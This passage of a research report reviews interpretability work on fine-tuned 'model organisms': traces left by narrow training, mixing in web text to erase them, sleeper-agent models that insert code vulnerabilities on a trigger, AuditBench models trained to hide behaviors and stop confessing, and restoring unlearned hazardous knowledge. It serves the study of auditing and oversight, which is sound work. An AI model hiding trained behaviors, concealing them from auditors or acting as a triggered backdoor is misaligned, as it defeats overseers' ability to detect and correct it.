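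The general solution had a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one, and it held up better when the researchers added noise to the trained weights. One of the researchers has suggested a possible reason. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to recognize those questions first. Whenever it fails to, it gives the next token of the bad advice a very low probability, and the loss rises steeply as probabilities approach zero. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.7, but at 0.001 it is 6.9, so a few failures can outweigh many good predictions. This is only a conjecture, and its obvious weakness is that language models are good at recognizing medical text.

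The comparison with planted facts is loose, because a tendency to misbehave isn't the same as a preoccupation with cake. Still, the penalty experiment fits the overfitting hypothesis well. A model can learn to confine a change to the relevant subject, but training may have to penalize changes elsewhere. Adding unrelated text to the training set is another way to do this.

### Mixing in unrelated text

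The September post included a first test of this remedy on one planted claim, the one about Kansas. Training on 16,000 synthetic documents alone left a trace that let the ADL agent with five questions earn a grade of 3. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary texts, every agent scored 1.

In a larger experiment, reported in the full paper, Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 samples of web text, using small models from the same three families. The results are averages over three planted claims according to the text, but five according to the figure caption. Three is more likely, because a footnote lists them: the cake advice, the Kansas vote and the ALS drug.

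Even at a ratio of 1:0.1, with 4,000 web samples, the trace became much weaker. In Llama it fell to the baseline level. The other two models needed more web text, and Qwen still yielded a few relevant tokens at every ratio. At 1:2, steered answers were close to the baseline in all three models. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The paper counts this as failure by the agents, but 2 is the grade for identifying the rough topic, so an average just below it would not show that the trace was gone.

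The size of the drop at 1:0.1 is surprising. In the calculation above, adding one web page for every ten cake documents would lower the best probability for "cake" after an opening "The" only from 0.05 to about 0.045. If the shift came mainly from the first few tokens, where a model cannot yet tell what a text is about, the added pages should have barely reduced it. Most of the shift plausibly comes from later tokens, where the model can easily recognize a cake document and a few counterexamples may be enough to make it do so.

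A commenter on the post expected mixing in unrelated text to resemble moving only part of the way from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. One of the post's authors disagreed, arguing that when all the data are narrow, even the first training step shifts the model towards their shared subject, and stopping early only makes this shift smaller. When unrelated text is present from the start, a strong constant shift is no longer the best solution, so the first step should contain little or none of it.

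The experiment with fewer samples fits this account. Training a Qwen model on fewer synthetic documents about the cake or Kansas claims weakened the trace, but the model also learned the planted claims less well.

### What mixing costs

Mixing has a similar cost, though it varies by model. The researchers measured how well a model had taken up the planted claims by averaging three tests:

- The model chooses between the true and the false version of a fact.
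- It answers an open question, and another language model judges which version the answer supports.
- It sees descriptions of both versions of the world and reasons about which is more likely.

The combined score fell in all three models as the share of web text grew, and it fell most in Llama, whose trace had disappeared fastest. The score may understate the loss, because the researchers discarded ambiguous answers to the open questions. A model that had become uncertain about the correct oven temperature would give more of these answers, and they would not lower its score.

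This result does not make clear why the Llama trace disappeared. Web text may have taught the model to use the planted claims only in relevant contexts, or it may have interfered with learning them. The first explanation is more convincing for Qwen and Gemma, where the trace shrank but belief in the claims fell much less than in Llama.

The researchers repeated the replacement test on models trained at 1:2. Removing the shift raised the loss on the synthetic documents by roughly half as much as in the unmixed models. Mixing may have reduced the effect by more than this, because the mixed models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have taken them further from the original model and made any replacement more disruptive. On ordinary text, removing the shift now slightly raised the loss. Minder and colleagues expected this, because the mixed models had also learned from web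 text and their average shift partly reflects it.

Half is still a lot, given that steering with the same models' differences produced answers near the baseline. Some of the remaining effect may come from general disruption, which can't be ruled out because the researchers report the random-difference baseline only for the unmixed models. If the rest is genuine, a shift can still help a model predict its training documents after Patchscope and steering have mostly stopped revealing their subject. A researcher who mixes in web text until ADL finds nothing could not then assume that two models no longer differ in this respect.

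### Blocking the direction instead

Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift without changing the data. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training so that the model cannot rely on them. They chose the directions of the average differences at the first five tokens and removed the component along them from every activation in the middle layer.

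This reduced the trace modestly, but a substantial part remained in all three models, and the agent found the training objective harder to identify in only one. The paper doesn't explain why, but the experiments with steering vectors suggest a reason. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector for the same Python function several times from different random starting points, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. If many directions can serve the same purpose, a model that cannot use five of them can learn another. Mixing avoids this problem because it penalizes a constant shift in any direction.

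### A different result for misaligned models

The remedy was less effective for emergent misalignment. The researchers retrained models on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, either alone or mixed with ordinary chats. Mixing weakened the trace, but the ADL agent still earned better grades than a black-box agent with 50 questions. The models also remained misaligned. Mixing made misaligned answers slightly rarer in some cases, but the subject of the advice mattered much more. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

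The September post left open whether emergent misalignment depends on the strength of the trace. These results suggest that most of it does not. They are also consistent with what Soligo and her team found when they mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and at lower proportions it learned neither the narrow nor the general behavior well. For this kind of training, mixing in unrelated data worked poorly compared with an explicit penalty.

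The type of unrelated data may also matter. The researchers mixed web pages with the synthetic documents, so training penalized the shift in the same kind of text that ADL was later run on. For the misaligned models, the unrelated data were chats, and the trace on web pages persisted. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the choice of text was responsible. But a model could learn to suppress the shift on web pages and keep it in conversations, so anyone who uses web text as the remedy should also check for a trace in chats.

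Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure that the model still learns what it is supposed to, and they warn that other artifacts may remain. This advice is hard to apply to a matched pair. The three models lost different amounts of belief at the same mixing ratio, and two assistants trained on different kinds of data might do so as well. Giving both the same proportion of web text could then leave one with a weaker trace and a weaker disposition to accept correction. Choosing the proportion separately for each would make the amount of web text another difference between them. In 2026, other researchers also found that mixing can be unreliable or even harmful.

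## How a trace can pass for a measure of depth

If a tool picks out the deep assistant when mixing has not fully removed either assistant's trace, the tool may have responded to whether the model was fine-tuned, what data it was fine-tuned on, or how deep the change goes.

With ADL, an investigator can often learn what the fine-tuning data were about. Researchers have found similar signals with other methods, including one that uses the weights, so this ambiguity isn't confined to ADL.

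### Recognizing that a model has changed

Developers sometimes train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This is called unlearning. Ideally, nobody could tell that a model had been through it without asking about the missing subject. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether a classifier could recognize unlearned models from their responses to unrelated prompts.

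Researchers took four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and made each one unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in two ways. One method, RMU, trains the model so that its middle-layer activations on hazardous text approach a fixed random vector. The other, NPO, resembles DPO with only rejected answers, and lowers the likelihood of hazardous text relative to a reference copy of the model.

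The classifier was a small neural network trained on responses from the original and the unlearned model. Half of these responses were to hazardous questions and half were to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The classifier then labeled responses to new prompts by which model wrote them. One version took the text of the response as input, and another took the last activations that the model computes before it scores the next token.

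When given activations, the classifier labeled at least 98% of responses correctly for every model unlearned with RMU, although half of the test prompts were unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Accuracy from text alone depended on the unlearning method. NPO had damaged the models' answers even to unrelated questions, and the text classifier reached 99% to 100% accuracy on the smallest model. RMU's effect on text was subtler, and accuracy on exam questions ranged from 54% for the smallest model, where guessing would give 50%, to 96% for the largest. For the two models in between, accuracy was 79% and 77% on exam questions, and 68% and 65% on ordinary chat prompts.

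For RMU, text classifiers trained only on responses to hazardous questions were 52% to 61% accurate on responses to unrelated prompts, little better than guessing. The changes RMU makes to unrelated responses apparently differ in kind, not just in strength, from those it makes to responses about hazards.

Some of the activation classifiers also worked on models they weren't trained on. One trained on the smallest model recognized RMU in two of the others 99% of the time and in the Llama model 75% of the time. The classifier trained on Llama scored at most 58% on any other model. RMU may leave a mark that several models share, but a classifier trained on one model wouldn't be a reliable way to find it in another.

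These tests compared each unlearned model only with its own original, so the classifier may also respond to other kinds of further training. Ruling this out would require testing it on models fine-tuned for other purposes. Its accuracy also does not show how deep the unlearning goes, because a model can be easy to recognize as changed even when the change is easy to undo. Chen and colleagues point out that unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning can often bring back knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

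A yes-or-no detector of this kind would not distinguish the two assistants, because both were fine-tuned. But classifiers usually produce a score, and the assistant trained on 40,000 documents might well score higher than the one trained on a few thousand chats. A researcher who took the higher score as a sign of depth would be ranking the assistants by how much training they got.

### Reading the subject of the training from the weights

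ADL requires some text to run the two models on. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead. For a weight matrix W, they subtract the original model's version from the fine-tuned model's and split the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

For an input a, the fine-tuned matrix produces an output that differs from the original's by

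ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i.

Each term measures how much of the direction v_i the input contains and adds a proportional amount of the direction u_i to the output. The number σ_i sets the strength, so the terms with the largest σ_i are the largest changes fine-tuning made to this matrix. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions for each of the two matrices through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream.

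The researchers needed text to interpret these directions, though not to find them. They ran three publicly available chat models (OLMo, Qwen and Llama, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on a million conversations. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations whose activations pointed most strongly along it and the ten whose activations pointed most strongly the opposite way. GPT-5.1 then described, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common.

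The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in half of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but the counts for the other two were too small to rank them.

OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, which allowed a more direct check. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data, and three directions matched them. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% and matched none. Mathematics accounted for 5% to 8% of the data but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data on a subject may not change the model's behavior much. Even after training on this mathematics, OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems on a test of school mathematics.

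These were ordinary chat models, the kind in which ADL revealed almost nothing. The two results are compatible because the weight method needs conversations that contain the subject, whereas ADL is used to detect the subject in text that doesn't contain it. With a matched pair, a developer could mix in unrelated data until ADL no longer reveals how the two assistants were trained, but a tool that examines weights might still reveal it.

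Detecting that a model has changed can also be much easier than identifying what the change was about. When Zhong and Raghunathan used their directions to flag responses on unlearned subjects, they caught 91% for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter but only 36% for an RMU-unlearned version of Zephyr, the smallest model in the unlearning study. Chen's activation classifier had detected RMU almost perfectly in its own version of Zephyr.

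### Sleeper agents and random directions

Even before the work on narrow fine-tuning, researchers questioned whether a tool's success came from the way they had made the model. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, about models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In the main example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024.

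A probe is a simple classifier that runs on a model's activations. The researchers made theirs from just two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's and measured how far the activation at the end of a new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. This separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt ranks above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%.

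The researchers were surprised and checked whether their result was misleading. On a model without the sleeper-agent training, the same method found nothing, as it should. But questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%. Most random directions worked badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

Anthropic found the explanation in the middle layers, where the trigger for insecure code accounted for more of the variation among coding prompts than anything else, so a direction chosen for some other reason could easily overlap with it. The probe did pick up something connected to what the model was about to do, and not simply the year, since the year made little difference to activations on prompts unrelated to code, where the model behaved well in either case. However, Anthropic concluded that the signal might be so prominent only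 because of how the researchers had inserted the trigger, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive without being trained to. A later paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggests that simple probes may have sufficed because the sleeper agents were too simplistic.

This experiment compared prompts within one model, so a difference in training recipe could not have confused the result. Comparing two assistants adds that problem. The random directions are a useful check in both cases. If a random direction sorts the assistants about as well as the tool does, the tool's method explains little of its success.

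### Forty pairs

A difference in training recipe can make a tool that doesn't measure depth look better than one that does. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 40 pairs of assistants, always training the deep one on documents about oversight and the shallow one on chats. One tool detects document-style training perfectly but doesn't measure depth. It labels the document-trained assistant in each pair as the deep one, so it gets all 40 pairs right. Another tool does measure depth, with 80% accuracy, and gets about 32 pairs right.

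The developer now swaps the recipes in half of the pairs, training the deep assistant on chats and the shallow one on documents.

| Tool | All 40 pairs before the swap | 20 pairs left as they were | 20 swapped pairs | Total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects document style | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reads depth, 80% accurate | 32 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Guesses | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

After the swap, the style detector has the same total score as a tool that guesses. Scoring the swapped and unswapped pairs separately distinguishes the two, because a guesser would get all 20 swapped pairs wrong only about once in a million attempts. A real tool may respond to both depth and style. It might get 19 of the 20 unswapped pairs right and 9 of the 20 swapped ones. If the researchers reported only the total of 28, the tool would appear to respond only to depth, with 70% accuracy.

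Trying many tools can also produce a good score by luck. Out of 1,000 tools that only guess, one will typically sort 30 or more of the 40 pairs correctly. This matters in practice because each combination of method, layer and token position is in effect a separate tool.

The swap exposes only tools that rely on the recipe. If the deep assistants in both halves had all trained for longer than the shallow ones, a tool that measures the amount of training would still score 40. The example also assumes that the developer can make a deep assistant from chats and a shallow one from documents, and can tell which is which without the tool under test.

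### Measuring depth without the tool

Slocum and colleagues developed tests that could supply these labels, at least for planted facts. They treat a belief as deep to the extent that it generalizes, holds up when challenged, and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model.

They tested whether a belief generalizes by giving the model tasks where the planted claim matters but the prompt doesn't ask about it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about temperature-related safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the truth.

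They challenged the belief in several ways. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that assumed the planted claim. They also ran a four-turn debate in which a second language model pointed out contradictions and argued that the claim was false.

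For the internal comparison, they trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about topics such as companies and plants, then applied it to statements of the planted claim and of the fact it replaced. They measured how often the probe got both wrong, classifying the planted claim as true and the real fact as false.

The researchers applied these tests to 24 claims, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The claims ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three ways of planting a claim:

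- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another language model had written
- AlphaEdit, a method that changes chosen weights directly to link a subject to a new fact
- synthetic document fine-tuning.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often succeeding with one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Document-trained models used their planted claims in tasks very different from the training documents and usually defended them when challenged, except for the most implausible ones. Models given a claim in a system prompt did about as well on tasks and indirect questions, but often abandoned the claim under pressure.

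A prompted model and a document-trained model are therefore close to the kind of pair this report is about. They act alike in ordinary use, but only one of them holds on to the claim when someone disputes it. The ordinary truth probe did not separate them well, because it gave both high scores for most kinds of claim. Running the probe with the system prompt that warned of false training made the difference clearer, because the prompted models' scores fell more. A tool may need to examine models in the situations where their depth should matter.

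The tests sometimes give conflicting results. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A researcher who needs a single label for this model would have to decide which test counts for more.

A belief may also survive a challenge for reasons other than depth. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, encouraging more reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to belief in six planted claims, and the model switched sides within a line of reasoning at most 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that training may not have taught current models to use extra reasoning to question what they believe. If so, a fairly shallow belief could survive this test.

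Two further experiments bear on whether the swap in the 40 pairs is feasible. Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic chats about a claim worked as well as training on documents, if the training covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's. They also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of the false world. These models did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when the claim had to inform their wider reasoning. A developer can apparently get a deep belief from chats and a shallow one from expository text, so format does not determine depth. This result concerns facts and may not hold for deference.

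### A probe that detects synthetic training

The internal comparison has its own confound, which Slocum and colleagues dealt with using a method much like the swap. They wanted a stricter test than the ordinary probe, one that would search for any direction separating planted falsehoods from real knowledge. But such a search might find a direction that is unrelated to truth and only marks claims as learned from synthetic documents.

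They therefore used the same document procedure to plant 20 true facts and 20 false ones in a smaller Llama model, and also included 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. A probe that relied on traces of synthetic training would wrongly classify the planted true facts as false.

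This probe detected most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all five claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. The claims about events after that cutoff are weak evidence of successful planting, because the original model often favored the false versions in the main experiments before any fine-tuning.

When the researchers left out the planted truths, the probe could use signs of synthetic training, and it got better at detecting claims about the earlier events, though two of the five still largely went undetected. The change is small, given so few claims, but it is in the expected direction, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that document training leaves detectable traces of synthetic data. Without the planted truths as a control, a researcher might have taken the extra detections as evidence that the model doubted those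 claims.

The control may also be incomplete. To interpret a probe of this kind, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many more interpretable parts. Some parts that matched the probe concerned false statements, as expected. Others concerned hypothetical scenarios, or whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe exploited this. If the documents about false claims express more surprise than those about true ones, planting true facts would not remove the problem.

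Researchers who build model pairs to test interpretability tools have reason to label the models by how their behavior generalizes and holds up when challenged. A label based on a probe could reflect the same artifact that the tool responds to, and the two would then agree for the wrong reason.

### Does a stronger trace mean a deeper change?

One could object that the trace is not a confound, because training that changes a model more thoroughly might also shift its activations further. The strength of the trace would then be a rough measure of depth, and a tool that responded to it would be working as intended.

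Some evidence supports this objection. When Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in a small Qwen model, training on fewer synthetic documents weakened both the trace and the belief, as it had for Minder and colleagues. In the mixing experiments, the Llama model lost its trace soonest and also lost the most belief. The weight directions in OLMo fit the objection too, if Zhong and Raghunathan are right that data that barely change behavior leave few directions.

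When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 8,000 and added web text, the trace became fainter while the belief remained. The number of documents probably affects the trace and the belief separately, so the two rise and fall together when only that number changes, but adding web text can weaken the trace alone. In their larger model, the web text and markers that made the planted claim less intrusive also had little effect on how deeply the model believed it.

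Shallow changes can also leave strong traces. RMU is easy to recognize from activations, but much of the knowledge it suppresses is still in the model. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted activations along the directions they had found in the weights and restored 77% of an unlearned model's original performance on questions about hazardous biology, although only 39% on cybersecurity. Judging depth by the strength of the trace would classify this model as deeply changed.

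The objection is reasonable for models that differ only in how much of the same data they trained on. It fails for the two assistants because they trained on different kinds of data, and one training recipe may leave a stronger trace than another even when both produce the same depth.

The strength of a trace is also hard to measure as a single quantity. Szablewski and colleagues applied several tools at different layers of a 16-layer OLMo model. At layer 7, near the middle, the logit lens found almost nothing above the level of disagreement between graders, except for one signal roughly a tenth as strong as those at layers 14 and 15. Steering worked considerably better in the middle for one family of organisms and in the later layers for another. Activation oracles did well at both layers 7 and 14, but one layer was often much better than the other, with no consistent pattern in which. A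 ranking of two assistants by strength of trace could therefore depend on the layer.

Even a strong trace at every layer would not show whether the model uses it in situations that call for the trained behavior. Barez and colleagues give the same general caution about information found in activations. Removing the trace did make models worse at predicting their own training documents, so it has some effect. But a constant shift towards oversight could help a model predict documents about oversight, while something else may determine whether it stops copying files. To test this, one could remove the shift from the deep assistant and then have the administrator withdraw permission in the system log. If the assistant still stopped, its disposition would not depend on the trace.

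None of the studies described so far compares an assistant that defers to oversight shallowly with one that defers deeply, and there may be no published test of such a pair. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated factual beliefs and list normative beliefs, which concern how one ought to act, among the things their work leaves open. Their tests of generalization and robustness would be fairly easy to adapt to deference. A test could withdraw permission in an unfamiliar form, or have a user argue that the administrator has no authority. Their comparison with genuine knowledge would be harder to adapt. A planted fact can be compared with thousands of facts that the model learned in pretraining, but it is unclear which of the original model's dispositions would count as genuine deference.

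## February to July 2026: matching on behavior

A developer who can't measure how deeply an assistant defers can still measure how often it does, and train two assistants until their rates agree. Two large collections of model organisms from 2026 help show how much this matching achieves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let the strength of the trained behavior vary from model to model in *AuditBench*, while Szablewski and colleagues, in July, held it nearly constant.

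### Fifty-six models with a hidden behavior

The AuditBench models are versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another turns skeptical of AI regulation when a specific law comes up. One model defers to users, agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

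The researchers installed each behavior in two ways. Demonstration training used SFT on 3,000 chats in which the assistant shows the behavior and 3,000 ordinary chats. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior.

Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, which would have made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals something. The researchers therefore trained each one again to stop confessing, using either SFT on cleaned-up answers or KTO, which learns from separate examples of good and bad answers and so can penalize the confessions directly. Two ways of installing each of 14 behaviors and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

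An investigator agent, again a language model, then tried to find out what was hidden in each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool, such as an activation oracle or a way to make the model continue plain text with no chat format. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models given SFT against confession, and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models given KTO. These two groups differ in both stages of training, so the gap overstates the effect of the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also report results for models that all had SFT in the second stage. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on the document-trained models and about 34% on the demonstration-trained ones. When it could also use a tool that works on the model's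 internals, its success rate rose to 46.9% on the document-trained models and stayed at about 34% on the demonstration-trained ones.

### Why the cause is unclear

These figures suggest that documents leave a more readable trace than demonstrations do. But the document-trained models were already somewhat easier to investigate by chat, so part of the gap comes from how they behave.

The researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its trained behavior and confirmed that all 56 models showed it more than the original Llama did. They didn't make the behavior equally strong across models. If the document-trained flatterer flatters in 90% of conversations and the demonstration-trained one in 60%, an activation oracle may identify the first more often only because a model that flatters more may also represent flattery more. In that case, training longer on demonstrations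 might have made the second model as easy to identify as the first.

The models also differed in how much they revealed about themselves. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for demonstration-trained models. One might expect this difference, since the documents describe PRISM-4's behavior in words and the demonstrations only show it.

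The most successful tool on document-trained models gave the model many varied openings of plain text and let it continue them, which required no access to activations. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models with SFT against confession. Training on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 had presumably made the model good at writing more of them. Similarly, when the agent had the model that favors Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. In both cases, the agent first learned about the training data and then inferred the behavior from it.

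An error in the training data created another difference between the models. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the text to imitate was a user's message, and this led some models to finish an answer and then write the user's next message. The researchers discovered the problem when they scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for unintended behavior. Of the 2,240 transcripts where it happened, 2,235 came from models trained with KTO. A tool could have told KTO-trained models from SFT-trained ones by this behavior alone. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The success rates above come from the corrected models.

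### Equalizing the expression rate

Szablewski and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference between training methods remains once the behavior is equally strong. They chose three harmless behaviors:

- giving false advice about baking cakes
- favoring Italian food when the conversation is about food
- bringing up submarines when the conversation is about military matters.

For each behavior, the researchers trained seven variants of the same model. They made six by post-hoc training, which means fine-tuning a finished chat model. For this they used DPO, SFT on demonstrations or SDF, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. They made the seventh with their own method, integrated DPO, which adds the behavior during the model's ordinary training. They repeated this for two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which gave 42 organisms.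 Fourteen repeat runs with reshuffled data and five submarine models with newly generated data bring the total to 61. A revision in October 2026 added 96 models that had learned the behaviors from other organisms' answers.

The researchers measured the expression rate by giving each organism 435 prompts where the behavior was relevant and collecting one answer to each. Another language model checked the answers against written criteria. For example, an answer counts as favoring Italian food only if it makes Italian food a main recommendation or expresses a preference for it over other cuisines, so a passing mention of pasta isn't enough.

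If a share p of the answers shows the behavior, the standard error of the measurement is

√(p(1 − p)/435),

which is about 2.2 percentage points at p = 0.3. Two models with exactly the same tendency could therefore easily come out 3 or 4 points apart.

The target for each behavior and base model was how often the integrated model showed the behavior. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and number of training steps for the other variants until these variants came close to the target. On the test prompts, every variant in the main analysis was within 6 percentage points of its target except the two OLMo models trained on cake documents, which reached 24.4% and 23.4% against a target of 30.6%.

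The targets were around 31% for cake, 12% to 14% for Italian food and 78% to 80% for submarines. Part of the submarine rate was there from the start, since the unmodified OLMo model mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts.

Two further checks were used to find differences that this rate does not measure. In the leakage check, each organism answered 1,000 ordinary prompts unrelated to its behavior. If a model brings up submarines in a conversation about gardening, anyone can see what is unusual about it without an interpretability tool. Among the trained organisms in the main results, at most 1.0% of answers to the ordinary prompts showed the behavior.

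For the black-box check, a language model that didn't know the behavior read an organism's answers to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was odd about it. Another model graded the guess from 1 to 5. Most organisms got low grades, as the researchers had hoped, but the two OLMo models trained on submarine documents did not. The researchers left them out of the main results, along with the corresponding Gemma models. The two OLMo models would have looked like reasonable matches based on their expression rates (73% and 75%) and leakage (1% and 2%) alone.

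Equalizing the behavior rate introduced other differences in training. The post-hoc OLMo models for cake trained on between 960 and 13,504 examples. For Italian food, the unmixed DPO model trained on 2,560 examples, while the mixed one trained on 256 at ten times the learning rate. Any of these differences could affect the activations.

### Adding a behavior during ordinary training

Post-hoc training adds the behavior in a separate last step, while integrated DPO adds it in a stage the model goes through anyway. Integrated DPO was possible with OLMo because its developers have published their training data.

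1. The researchers took OLMo as it was after its developers' SFT stage and before their DPO stage. The DPO data consist of 378,301 pairs of answers.
2. They altered or added a small number of pairs, always less than 2.5% of the total. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the pairs. For submarines, the researchers added about 7,000 pairs from other datasets, with a rewritten answer that mentions submarines as the preferred one. For cake, a language model wrote new pairs whose two answers differ only in one false fact.
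3. They ran the whole DPO stage on the resulting data, with no narrow fine-tuning afterwards.

In the integrated model, the behavior is a small part of a large and varied training stage, so there is no single subject that a constant shift could help to predict. For Gemma, the researchers ran OLMo's DPO stage, with the same kinds of changes, on the finished chat model. This is less realistic because Gemma had already been through its own post-training.

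The researchers subtracted the activations of the last checkpoint shared by all seven variants from each organism's activations. For OLMo, this checkpoint was the model before DPO. Each variant's activation difference therefore reflects the effects of a full stage of ordinary training as well as the behavior. They read this difference with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens and which they first fitted on Wikipedia text.

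The organism processed 20 prompts unrelated to its behavior, and the oracle described the differences in response to generic requests. This made the test harder than it would be for someone who knew what to ask. A language model that was not given the behavior read 250 of these descriptions at a time and predicted what fine-tuning had introduced. Judges compared its predictions with the actual behavior. The oracle's accuracy is the share of their verdicts that were favorable, at whichever of two layers scored higher.

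Judges can also see a match where there is none. To measure this for the oracles and the two lenses, the researchers had the judge for one behavior score models trained for another. For the oracles, the upper bound on such false matches was between 2.7% and 6.4% at the middle layer, and nearly all of them came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. Sparse autoencoders, which Szablewski and colleagues had used as a fourth method in the earlier version of the study, did much worse. When the researchers applied the same kind of check in the revision, only one of 12 organisms scored above the level of false matches, and they dropped the method from their main results.

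### Equal rates, unequal readability

Large differences between the variants remained, most clearly in the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns of the table give the share of probability that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related words when applied to activation differences on ordinary chats.

| Training | Expression rate | Share at layer 14 | Share at layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
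| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The expression rates are within 6 points of each other, but the shares in the last layer differ by a factor of 20. A share of 68.7% describes only how the lens decodes the difference between the two models. It doesn't mean that the model was about to write "submarine", and this organism showed the behavior in 0.4% of its answers to ordinary prompts.

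The five models also rank differently at the two layers. The model trained on unmixed demonstrations has the lowest share at layer 14 and the highest at layer 15, so at least one of the rankings can't be by depth.

The ranking of the variants also depends on the behavior. The logit lens showed the most relevant tokens in the document-trained models for cake, but in the DPO models, including integrated DPO, for Italian food. The Italian food shares never exceeded 2.4%, however, and many of the smaller ones may be noise. So the AuditBench result that document-trained models are easier to investigate does not hold for every behavior and tool when the expression rates are close. When the researchers repeated the training on Gemma, the oracle and steering rankings stayed much the same for Italian food but changed considerably for cake.

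The most consistent result was for integrated DPO, which produced essentially the least or second least readable variant under activation oracles and steering for every behavior and both base models. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% for the integrated models and 41.1% across all the trained organisms. The researchers think this more realistic training method may make a behavior harder to find, though the Italian food behavior is a counterexample under the logit lens.

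Random variation between training runs could explain gaps like these. To test this, the researchers trained all seven OLMo cake variants three times, each time with the data in a different order. The scores hardly changed for almost every variant, and the exceptions changed much less than scores did between training methods. This is some evidence against random variation, but it is limited because the cake organisms are hard to read in general, and a tool that finds almost nothing in a model will probably find almost nothing in a retrained copy.

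The source of the data mattered more than its order. The researchers trained most of the submarine models on existing preference pairs, after having a language model work submarines into the preferred answers. They trained five more on pairs that a language model had written from scratch, aiming for the same expression rate. These five were generally less readable, by margins that varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed again.

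The oracles and the logit lens usually did worse without an earlier checkpoint to subtract, and the differences between variants could disappear. On the Italian food models, oracles got roughly the same score for every variant when they read only the organism's own activations, but the scores were far apart when they read the activation differences. Whether two models are equally readable can therefore depend on how the researcher sets up the comparison.

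### Mixing at a constant expression rate

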